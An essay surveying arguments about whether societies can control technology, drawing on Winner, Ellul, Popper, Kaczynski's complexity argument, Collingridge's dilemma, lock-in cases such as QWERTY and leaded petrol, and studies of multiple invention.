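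Winner thought that when these beliefs fail, the result is technological drift. Every innovation may well achieve its intended effect, but it also has effects that nobody intended. These effects change the conditions in which people make their next decisions. A society can change a great deal in this way without moving toward any particular goal. In Ellul's account, by contrast, technique has its own direction, set by efficiency. Drift is much easier to believe because it requires no hidden logic, only that people cannot follow the consequences of what they and others do.

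In a later essay, *Technologies as Forms of Life*, Winner compared people's attitude to these changes with sleepwalking. He gave three reasons for it. People think of technologies as tools they can pick up and put down, which discourages questions about lasting effects. The people who make a device are usually not the people who use it, so neither group thinks much about how it affects the other's life. And new technologies change everyday routines while people are focused on the task in hand. Someone buying a first car, for example, is thinking about getting to work and hardly at all about how a town will change once everybody has a car.

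Sleepwalking is a more hopeful diagnosis than Ellul's because sleepwalkers can wake up. But it may be too hopeful, since a buyer who foresaw the future town in detail would still have to get to work and could not change the town alone.

### When means choose the ends

Winner used the term *reverse adaptation* for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have, rather than first deciding what they want and then looking for a way to get it. In passages from his book that Mars Hill Audio reprints, he describes two ways this happens. The first is psychological, as people come to value speed, precise measurement and productivity for their own sake and apply them in parts of life where they would once have seemed out of place. The second lies in how institutions arrange decisions. Everyone treats the goal as already known and considers only which method reaches it best, so "questions of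 'how' tend to overpower and retailor questions of 'why'".

The American space programme is one illustration of Winner's idea. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA then assembled the rockets, launch sites and workforce to do it. After the landing of July 1969, NASA had the means but no comparable goal. Its planners proposed a permanent space station and a reusable shuttle to carry crews and supplies there, but the government would not pay for both. NASA kept the shuttle and looked for other uses for it. By the time President Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972, its main selling point was cheap, routine launches rather than service to a station.

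This fits Winner's definition, but it is weak evidence that anyone had lost control. Elected politicians had been cutting NASA's budget since the mid-1960s, and the agency gave up three planned Moon landings. Politicians could still shrink the means even while the agency was looking for ends to justify them.

Fitting ends to the available means is also often sensible. A woman who takes up music because she inherited a piano does this, and nobody would say that the piano controls her. Reverse adaptation becomes worrying when people would reject the new end if they openly compared it with the old one, and when the institution is arranged so that nobody makes the comparison. A school that first used examinations to find out what its pupils had learned, but now teaches only what examinations can measure, has probably reached that point.

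Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology and cities, argued in his 1964 essay *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* that people put up with such changes because they are offered a "magnificent bribe". The modern technical order offers its members food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even a privileged minority could hardly have had before. In return, they must ask for nothing the system does not provide and accept whatever it does provide in the amounts it requires. Mumford thought that people have no further choice once they take the offer. In a passage Winner quotes, he hoped for escape through something like a spontaneous religious conversion that would put human personality back above machines.

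The bribe adds a motive missing from Ellul's automatism, since people comply because they get something in return. But people do not lose control merely by accepting a good offer. Ellul describes how many nineteenth-century workers were hostile to the new methods, which had brought them twelve-hour days and miserable housing, but accepted them as their hours fell and their diet improved. A follower of Mumford could call this a bribe, yet *Technique and Control* credits the improvement to unions, protests, reform movements and revolutions, so the workers had fought for much of what they received. Mumford's argument is stronger about what happens afterwards. When nearly everyone has accepted the car, the bus company cuts its services, and a person who would now prefer the bus can no longer choose it.

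### What survives

Winner eventually turned against Ellul for leaving out human agency. He thought technology was only "semiautonomous", because people let it get out of control by treating political decisions as purely technical. Technologies act as a kind of legislation, he argued, setting "the basic pattern and content of human activity", so citizens should help shape them and engineers should make them flexible enough to change later. He even suggested that people disconnect some systems for a time to find out how much they had come to depend on them.

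People who let control go may not be able to take it back. A town that neglects its harbour, for example, may be unable to pay for dredging once the harbour has silted up. When Winner returned to the subject in 1995, he framed the issue as what "humanity as a whole" will make of its technologies, but humanity as a whole has no procedure for deciding this. In the same article he agreed with Ellul that, on a broad view, one can hardly be confident that social choices about technology are "firmly in anyone's grasp at all". He and Ellul disagreed more about the chances of remedying this situation than about whether it existed.

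Winner also granted the social constructivists' point that all technologies are socially produced. On their account, riders settled the shape of the modern bicycle when they came to want transport more than sport. Ellul could have granted this as well, because his claim was about what the whole accumulation of techniques does to society. Studies of single devices can't refute that claim, however many there are, but they do count against the idea that efficiency alone decides which design wins.

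*In and Out of Control*, a philosophical paper on Ellul, credits him with a naturalistic theory. He attributes the displacement of other values to conditions in modern societies that one can study, whereas Heidegger appealed to ways of relating to Being. The paper separates Ellul's account of the essence of technique, which is efficiency, from his account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. The two are incompatible, because techniques can multiply by themselves only if people can copy them from one setting to another, and a method that people can reuse in many settings has no single essence that fixes what it will do in all of them. The paper therefore drops the essence but keeps the claim that techniques spread by copying, drawing on Jacques Derrida's idea that a written sign can be repeated in contexts its author never imagined.

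According to the revised theory, technical change may be "self-augmenting and uncontrollable", much as Ellul described, but there are no grounds for saying that it prescribes a particular set of values. This seems about right. A card index that helps a health service find unvaccinated children will also help a secret police force find dissidents, and we cannot predict from the spread of card indexes how a country will use them.

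*Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* (Lovasz 2023) defends Ellul and goes further, drawing on Luhmann, a German sociologist who divided modern society into systems such as law and the economy, each working by its own operations. Lovasz argues that technology is another such self-referential system, autonomous both from the other systems and from human beings. But law refers to itself about as much as any system does, since judges decide what the law is largely by consulting earlier law, and a parliament can still change it by a vote. Self-reference may explain why a system resists outside direction, but it does not show that outside direction fails.

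Without the doctrine of efficiency, Ellul's theory describes a process in which people copy and combine methods for their own reasons, and each result gives others more to work with. Nobody has to intend the combined result, and often nobody is responsible for examining it. This is enough to leave much of technology uncontrolled in practice, although a court or legislature with authority over a particular use can still forbid it. Ellul believed that any institution that forbade a use against a technical imperative would eventually lose. He gave very little evidence for this, and it did not hold for the courts that restricted medical experiments.

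## The limits of foresight and the cost of changing course

Ellul blamed the loss of control over technique largely on the decline of churches, guilds and other bodies that could once refuse a new method. But even a body with full authority needs some idea of what a method will do before accepting or refusing it. Some writers argue that the future of technology is unpredictable in principle, so control is impossible however well people organise themselves. Others argue more modestly that people do find out what a technology does, but usually only after it has become expensive to change.

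### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for unpredictability in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that social science can discover where history is going, which he attributed to Marxists among others. His argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
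2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can make forecasts in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists are aiming at something impossible.

The claim that knowledge influences history is hard to deny, and for technology it is almost true by definition, since an invention is new knowledge of how to do something. Popper's argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He reasoned that if knowledge really grows, people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with the wheel. Anyone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention would have had to explain what a wheel was, and so would have invented it.

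Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery but much less so about other facts. People described flying machines centuries before anyone knew how to build one. Moore's law, that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades, although nobody in 1965 could have described the chips of 2005. Popper also accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. An article in Mises Wire mentions a defence of Marx on similar grounds, that he described tendencies rather than certainties. It sets this defence aside because Popper's argument applies to anyone who claims to know the future course of history.

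Even if all five steps of Popper's argument are right, they support a conclusion only about prediction. Extending it to control requires assuming that nobody can control what they cannot predict, which Popper did not believe. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small reforms that people correct as they see the results. His argument does put one limit on control in principle, because nobody can choose an outcome that nobody can describe. No government in 1800 could have decided to have penicillin, but it could have paid for research into fevers, and a later government could have banned penicillin once it existed.

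### Kaczynski on complexity

Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician and convicted murderer whose bombs killed three people, adds the missing premise in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2020). The first chapter argues that no society can ever rationally control its own development.

Part of the argument is that a modern society has so many interacting parts that any intervention has effects that spread in unexpected directions. Kaczynski notes that calculating rational prices for the American economy alone would require handling at least 60 trillion simultaneous equations. That figure is part of the case against economic planning, which is also based on the wide dispersal of the relevant knowledge.

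Faster computers might deal with size, so he adds an argument from chaos. In a chaotic system a tiny error in the starting data soon ruins the forecast. Kaczynski gives an example that needs only a pocket calculator. Take a starting number *x*₀ between 0 and 1 and work out each new number from the last one by the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 3.7 × *x*ₙ × (1 − *x*ₙ)

Each extra decimal place in the starting number extends the forecast by only six or seven terms, so forecasting twice as many terms requires about twice as many decimal places. Kaczynski thinks a technologically advanced society almost certainly contains some chaotic part that can affect the whole.

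His last step resembles Popper's. Even if a future computer could predict the development of a society as complex as today's, the society that owned it would be far more complex, partly because it contained the computer. The computer's forecasts would also affect what people did, which might make the forecasts wrong.

Few people would dispute that all this makes a complete, detailed and long-range forecast impossible. Kaczynski himself allows that rougher predictions are possible despite chaos. We can predict that summer will be warmer than winter, for example, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next year.

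In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) rejects most of Kaczynski's thinking but agrees that "control presupposes prediction". He points out that nobody could have known the printing press would set off the Reformation. He also notes that Kaczynski predicts with great confidence that industrial society will lead to either human extinction or a life like that of domestic animals, which fits badly with the view that societies cannot foresee their own development. Moen separates the problem of knowledge from a problem of coordination, which would remain even if people could foresee everything.

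Kaczynski supports the theory with a list of reformers whose plans went wrong, but his standard of success here is much too high. He counts Otto von Bismarck among the failures, partly because Bismarck would have been horrified by Hitler, who took power 35 years after Bismarck's death. Yet Bismarck unified Germany and gave it a political structure that lasted until 1918. If control means determining everything that happens afterwards, nobody has ever controlled anything. Prohibition in the United States is a better example of an unwelcome surprise. By Kaczynski's account, it cut drinking by 60 or 70 per cent but enriched organised crime. Americans had failed to foresee the consequences, but they still corrected the mistake by repealing Prohibition in 1933, only fourteen years after writing it into the constitution.

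### Control without forecasts

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. It works by negative feedback, which Asaro describes as a loop in *An historical essay on cybernetics*. A mechanism receives information about the result of its action, compares the result with a goal, and acts again to reduce the difference. An open window, a cold night and a party of guests all disturb the temperature, and the same loop deals with each of them.

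The thermostat does depend on one prediction. Its designer had to know that the heater would warm the room, and roughly by how much. So the premise that control requires prediction is true only in a weak sense. People who steer by feedback need to know what their next correction will probably do, but they don't need to know where the whole process is going.

Kaczynski anticipated this reply. He compares a society to a car rolling down a rough hillside, whose driver can avoid the worst bumps by turning the wheel and correcting each mistake. He gives several reasons why nobody can steer a society this way. People disagree about where to go. Even when they agree, each person may do better by leaving the work to others. Leaders also have much less power than their titles suggest. President Truman complained that he spent most of his time persuading people to do what they should have done anyway,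 and Stalin's government could not stop Soviet workers from changing jobs.

These difficulties are serious, but they concern how people are organised rather than chaos or foresight, so at most they show a lack of control in practice. They also vary from case to case. Kaczynski's own example of a collective problem is taxes, which hardly anyone would pay voluntarily but most states collect quite successfully by force of law. His chapter therefore gives no reason to think control is impossible in principle.

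Feedback has requirements of its own. There must be a goal, a way of measuring how far off the result is, and a suitable set of responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, studied the last of these, and his result is known as the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

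V stands for variety, the logarithm of the number of different states something can be in. D is the set of disturbances, R the set of responses available to the regulator, and E the set of outcomes that still occur. K is the variety that buffering removes before the regulator acts.

Suppose a waterworks may receive any of eight kinds of polluted water, each of which needs its own treatment. In base-2 logarithms, V(D) is 3. If the works has only two treatments, V(R) is 1, so V(E) is at least 2 and people will get at least four qualities of water from their taps. To guarantee a single quality, the works needs eight treatments. A large reservoir upstream could dilute the pollution enough to reduce the eight kinds to four. Then K would be 1, and two treatments could reduce the number of outcomes to two.

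People often quote the law without K, as a rule that a controller must have at least as much variety as its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that this version is false. A bacterium has only two actions, making random movements more often or less often, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a very complicated environment.

A parliament that can respond to a new technology only by passing a general statute has few responses to many possible problems. It can gain more responses by setting up inspectors, courts and local authorities that treat different cases differently. These bodies do not need to predict which problem will arise, but they need to have the right response available when it does, and they may still choose the wrong one.

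A veto needs far fewer kinds of response. The emergency stop on a factory machine is a single response that works for nearly every fault, because the machine ends up in the same state whatever was wrong with it. Ashby's arithmetic does not apply, since it assumes that one response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. A society that can refuse or withdraw a technology is similarly protected against effects it did not foresee, but only if people notice the harm in time and can manage without the technology. Shutting off a hospital's electricity, unlike stopping a fairground ride, could endanger people who depend on it.

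### Collingridge's dilemma

Both conditions tend to fail as a technology matures. The British researcher David Collingridge examined this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

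The harmful effects of technology are often unintended. In a 1936 paper, the sociologist Robert Merton traced unintended consequences to ignorance and error, but also to the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the first result of an action so much that they do not look for others. An unintended effect may therefore have been foreseeable. Carmakers did not intend road deaths, but after the first few years anyone could have expected them. By contrast, the chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930 had no reason to suspect that the gases would damage the ozone layer.

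*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why harms are also harder to see than benefits. The benefits of an innovation are usually concrete and immediate and go to people who can pay for them, while the harms are more often delayed and spread over many people. So a buyer may learn everything about a product that matters to her and still learn nothing about how it affects everyone else.

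Collingridge's study of energy planning shows how hard it can be to learn even from experience. Planners of the electricity supply thought a shortage would be far worse than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so demand rose as forecast, which seemed to justify another generous forecast and more building. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". As Genus and Stirling explain, it made expanding the existing system look like a less serious mistake than investing in efficiency or in smaller, local sources of supply. The forecasts were correct only because the planners' own decisions helped to make them true, and the planners never found out how much electricity people would have wanted otherwise.

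Growth in American electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities cancelled around a hundred nuclear reactors they had ordered. Cancelling a reactor was fairly cheap before construction started but expensive once it was half-built.

Collingridge based his remedy on this difference. Since people will make mistakes whatever they do, he wanted them to prefer decisions they could correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and he thought people should also ask how quickly they would discover the mistake and how much damage it would do in the meantime. Long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure are bad signs. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

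Keeping a decision correctable costs money. Suppose a region can build one large power station for £1,000 million, or ten small ones with the same total output for £120 million each. If demand grows as expected, the small stations cost £200 million more. If it grows half as much, the region can stop after five of them and spend £600 million, while the large station still costs £1,000 million. The small stations have the lower expected cost if the chance of slow growth is more than one in three. Collingridge would have disliked this calculation, because he thought it was misleading to assign probabilities to outcomes when people do not know how likely they are. He preferred the simpler rule that people who do not know what correcting a mistake will cost should choose the option with low fixed costs.

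His advice is sensible for power stations, but he extended it to say that people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. A vaccine factory or a railway tunnel has to be more or less complete before it is any use. Genus and Stirling, who are sympathetic to him, admit that his position is hard to reconcile with problems like climate change, which seem to require large and rapid changes. They add that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it.

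The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have since had remarkable success in limiting environmental and safety risks. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators may know little about a new industrial process, but they know what sulphur dioxide does and can measure how much the chimney emits. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers deal with poorly understood risks by building in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment.

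Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma. The article puts the eventual deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident at about 4,000, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power station pollution in the United States in 2010 alone. This comparison is good evidence against the view that nuclear power was too dangerous to manage. But it doesn't address Collingridge's complaint that reactors are slow to build and expensive to abandon, since a safe technology can still be very hard to change.

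Even in the successful cases, regulation usually came late. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. The article accepts that catching up counts as success only if nature can recover in the meantime. It also identifies cases where control remains difficult, such as harms that work through a newly discovered mechanism, as with chlorofluorocarbons, and harms that depend on how people change their behaviour, as with the suburbs that grew up around the car.

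### Momentum and lock-in

Collingridge called the process by which a technology becomes harder to change "entrenchment". The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied large systems such as electricity networks, described the same process as "technological momentum". In his view, society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, but the balance shifts as the system grows. A growing system acquires factories, power lines, engineers with specialised skills, university courses, investors and laws. The people involved all have reasons to keep it going in roughly the same direction.

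Hughes introduced the idea in 1969 with a study of the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen under high pressure. After the war it looked for other ways to use its staff and equipment for high-pressure chemistry. It made methanol, and then, as part of the combine IG Farben, it spent huge sums on making petrol from coal. When the price of oil collapsed, this petrol could not compete. In December 1933 Hitler's government, which wanted fuel for rearmament, signed a contract with IG Farben that guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes thought the firm's commitment to the process helped draw it into this arrangement.

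The directors could have refused the contract and written off the plant, so momentum did not force them to sign. Hughes distinguished momentum from autonomy. A system with momentum is like a heavy lorry, which is hard to stop or turn but has no destination of its own, and a strong enough push will change its course. The oil shortages of the 1970s, for example, pushed American manufacturers towards smaller cars after decades of building large ones. A weakness of the physical comparison is that it gives no way to measure a system's momentum except by seeing how hard the system is to change.

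The economist W. Brian Arthur made one part of the process exact in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose two new technologies, A and B, do the same job, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, perhaps because repair shops and spare parts become easier to find. Users come along one at a time in random order and choose whichever is better for them at that moment. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, naturally prefer B. If *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of earlier adopters, the benefits might be:

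| | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + *n*A | 7 + *n*B |
| Type S | 7 + *n*A | 10 + *n*B |

The first users follow their tastes, but by chance several more R users than S users may turn up early on. Once A is four adopters ahead, the next S user gets 7 + 4 = 11 from A, compared with 10 from B, so she chooses A too. That increases A's lead, and everybody chooses A from then on. A lead of three leaves S users indifferent, and we can assume that they then stay with B. If R and S users are equally likely to come next, one technology takes a lead of four after sixteen adoptions on average, and each has an even chance of winning.

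Nobody can predict the winner from the users' tastes or from the qualities of the two technologies, which are perfectly balanced. Someone who wanted B to win could have arranged it very cheaply at the start, and the price rises with every adoption:

| Lead of A over B | Extra benefit of A to the next R user | Extra benefit of A to the next S user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 104 | 107 | 101 |

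When A leads by four, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 persuades the next S user to choose B. A hundred adoptions later, the subsidy must exceed 101. This increase illustrates the part of Collingridge's dilemma in which changing a technology becomes expensive once it is widely used.

In this example the S users lose out, but society as a whole does equally well with either technology. Arthur also showed that everyone can end up with the worse one. Suppose A is worth 10 to every user at first and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first user chooses A because it is worth more to her, and every later user does the same for the same reason. But after four adoptions A is worth 14, whereas B would have been worth 16 if those users had chosen it instead.

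The result depends on the model's assumptions. Users decide once, ignore what later users will do, and cannot make agreements with one another. Nobody owns B, so no company sells it at a loss to build a following, as firms with a promising product often do. The advantage of having more users also has to keep growing. If it levelled off at 2, an S user would never get more than 9 from A, and both technologies would survive. We therefore cannot assume that every successful technology is an example of lock-in, and have to look for evidence of it in particular markets.

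### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners worked out most of the arrangement around 1870, partly to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. Later machines didn't have this problem, but by then typists had learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a keyboard that he claimed was much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which the greater speed of retrained typists repaid the cost of their training within ten days. Hardly anyone switched, and David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system.

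Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's study had poor controls and that Dvorak had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war. They gave more weight to Earle Strong's 1956 test for the US government, in which ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to reach their old QWERTY speeds on the Dvorak keyboard. Strong then gave further training to them and to ten typists who had stayed with QWERTY, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Studies of finger movements put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent. QWERTY had also beaten several rival keyboards in the early years, when typewriter companies competed in public speed contests.

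Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about Dvorak. An advantage of a few per cent would not justify a month of retraining for most typists, so it was reasonable to stay with QWERTY. Switching now requires almost nothing besides the retraining, because anyone can change a computer's keyboard layout in the settings, but very few people do. Liebowitz and Margolis define a harmful lock-in as one where people knew about a better alternative, could have adopted it, and would have gained enough to justify switching. They doubt that there are many real examples.

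But David's critics were mainly defending markets against the charge of inefficiency, which is a separate matter from control. QWERTY may be about as good as any other keyboard, but today's typists still use it because of what typists did in the 1880s. The inventor of a much better design would face the same obstacle. The critics have shown that the obstacle did little harm in this case, and perhaps that a large enough advantage would overcome it.

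### How people have reversed entrenchment

Driving on the left is a purer case of lock-in than any keyboard layout, because a driver who switches alone will probably be killed. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and the authorities spent four years altering roads, buses and signs. Early in the morning of 3 September 1967, all the traffic in the country moved to the other side. The state was able to make a change that no driver could make alone, but it was expensive and would have cost much less in 1920.

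Leaded petrol was harder to phase out, because a powerful industry defended it. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking, and within a few decades nearly all petrol contained it. Carmakers designed engines around the fuel. Public health experts had warned about lead in the 1920s, but the industry paid for the work of the leading authority on the subject, Robert Kehoe. Genus and Stirling report that his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge used the name "Kehoe problem" for the danger that a few experts will dominate a field so thoroughly that nobody finds their errors.

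The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe in 1965 with evidence that people carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Leaded petrol finally lost its dominant position, however, because of new limits on smog. To meet them, carmakers decided to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so they now needed unleaded petrol themselves. From 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency made larger filling stations sell it. In Arthur's model, this removed the main disadvantage of the less popular product, because the first owners of the new cars could fill up almost anywhere. Owners of old cars went on buying leaded petrol until the cars wore out. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

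So people did regain control over leaded fuel, but it took nearly a century from the first warnings, and lead harmed children in the meantime. The change was easier because cars wear out in ten or fifteen years and filling stations could sell an unleaded fuel that did the same job. Motoring as a whole has no such substitute, so a government that wanted to replace the car would have to provide another way of getting to work before it could expect people to give up their cars.

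## Whether the course of invention is fixed or chosen

Sweden changed which side of the road people drove on, and American regulators removed lead from petrol, but in both cases the technology already existed. A stronger form of determinism holds that people cannot choose which technologies are invented. The bluntest recent defence of this view is *The future of AI is already written*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025). They wrote the essay, which ends with a job advertisement, for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

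On one view, people's choices make little difference to which technologies humanity develops, in what order or in what form. Humanity, on this view, is like a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning one technology or promoting another, but the barriers will only delay its arrival at the bottom.

Barnett and his co-authors rely on three observations. First, inventions depend on earlier inventions, so nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Second, inventors working independently often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently extracted aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Third, societies with no contact develop similar technologies, as the Spanish saw when they reached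 the Aztec empire in 1519. The essay concludes that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. It infers that machines able to replace workers completely will come anyway, and that people can only choose whether to speed up their arrival.

Some inventions depend on others, which rules out some orders of invention but leaves many possible. If ten inventions all depend on electricity but not on each other, they can follow it in any of 3,628,800 orders. An invention can also come long after its prerequisites. A hot-air balloon needs only cloth or paper, rope and a fire, and people had all of these for thousands of years before the Montgolfier brothers flew one in 1783.

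Roger Koppl, Stuart Kauffman and their colleagues have modelled invention mathematically as the combination of existing things. They wrote in 2023 that cars emerge from the division of labour "like stones heaved out of the New England soil". In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, Diamond (2026) objects that the core of this model leaves out human agency, although other passages give people a role. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to Ellul's law that techniques multiply by combining.

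### The completion conjecture and four meanings of "inevitable"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more careful version of the idea, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, and not particular devices. It does not specify when or in what order they will be developed. A civilisation that destroyed itself or abandoned research for good would not be a counterexample, because the conjecture assumes that development continues. It is still a bold claim, because it would be false if some possible technology turned out to be too hard to develop however long people tried, or if people carried on with research in general but never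 pursued one important capability. Nobody can refute it by pointing to a missing capability, because that capability might arrive later.

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean that somebody will invent it, that it will arrive at about a certain time, that it will take a certain form, or that people will use it widely. The history of printing suggests that the first claim can be true without the others. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in China around 1040, and Johannes Gutenberg began printing with metal type in Mainz around 1450. If Gutenberg knew nothing of the Asian printers, as seems likely, people invented movable type at least twice, but four centuries apart and in different materials. Chinese printers mostly went on carving whole pages in wood, because a book could need thousands of different characters. European printers needed only a few dozen letters, and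 movable type spread across the continent within fifty years.

Even in one place, a long time can pass between an invention and its wide use. Gunsmiths were already making revolvers in the 1500s, according to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, but revolvers became common only after Samuel Colt patented his in the 1830s.

### How often inventors arrive together

Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, reasons that if inventors keep independently arriving at the same invention at about the same time, rerunning history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order. Sociologists have collected such cases for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus, the telegraph and the telephone. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple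 Discoveries in Science*, noted that people had independently rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery for centuries. By 1961 he had counted 261 cases himself.

Merton took such cases, which he called multiples, as evidence that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. People have some control over which problems investigators work on, because governments and firms decide which research to fund.

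Ogburn and Thomas searched histories of science for discoveries made independently by more than one person and left out those made by only one. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy points out that their list therefore shows that such multiple discoveries happen, but not how often. Some of the cases also weren't independent. For example, the list has nine claimants for the telescope, including Galileo, who built his after hearing about the Dutch one.

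Anyone who compiles such a list must also decide what counts as the same discovery. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines a multiple as independent work that leads to a "similar" theory or invention, which leaves much to judgement. Ogburn and Thomas excluded the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey had made such different contributions. But they counted both Louis Daguerre and Henry Talbot as inventors of photography, although Daguerre made single pictures on silvered plates and Talbot eventually made paper negatives from which he could print copies. They also credited five people with the conservation of energy. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied that case in 1959 and found that the pioneers had mostly said different things, which physicists only later recognised as parts of one theory. A loose standard produces more multiples, but those multiples support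 only the claim that somebody will invent something similar.

Merton went further and held that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes the view, others would have made these discoveries too if the first announcement had not led them to stop looking. Some direct evidence comes from Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's observation that others made them again. One was Ohm's law, the relation between voltage and current, which Cavendish had found by 1781 and Georg Ohm published in 1827.

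Chance could produce multiples as well. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up and grab one at random. The probability that exactly *k* men grab a particular apple is roughly

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

where μ is the average number of men per apple, in this case 1. Price compared the result with Merton's cases:

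| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Apples, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 8 | 1 |

This is a close fit for a model that contains neither geniuses nor a spirit of the age. Merton has more cases with five or more discoverers than the model predicts, probably because some problems attract many more people than others.

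If the model is right, people can produce a long list of multiples and still miss more than a third of what they could have found. But the figures for no discoverer and one discoverer come entirely from the model, since nobody can count discoveries that were never made. The model also ignores forestalling, which would hide many multiples. If people keep reaching, a second round would cut the 368 missed apples to 135, and only about seven would remain after five rounds. Pure chance is therefore consistent with Bostrom's conjecture, as long as researchers go on searching the same tree, but it gives little support to predictions of when a discovery will come.

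Researchers have since tried to measure how common multiples are. Clancy cites a 1966 survey in which 1.2 per cent of academics said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where nearly everyone deposits results in one database before publication, two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of proteins. The rate for American patents was far lower. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02 per cent of the patents granted on applications from a comparable period.

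Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If the chance each year is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years falls to 12 per cent.

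Brian Potter looked only at important inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 from a Wikipedia timeline covering 1800 to 1970 and searched the history of each for rival inventors. In 105 cases more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and in 72 cases more than one had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel independently. The proportion hardly varied between decades or fields. Potter admits that independence was often hard to judge. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed his process for vulcanising rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. The timeline also includes only inventions that somebody made and that proved important, so it can't show what else people could have invented.

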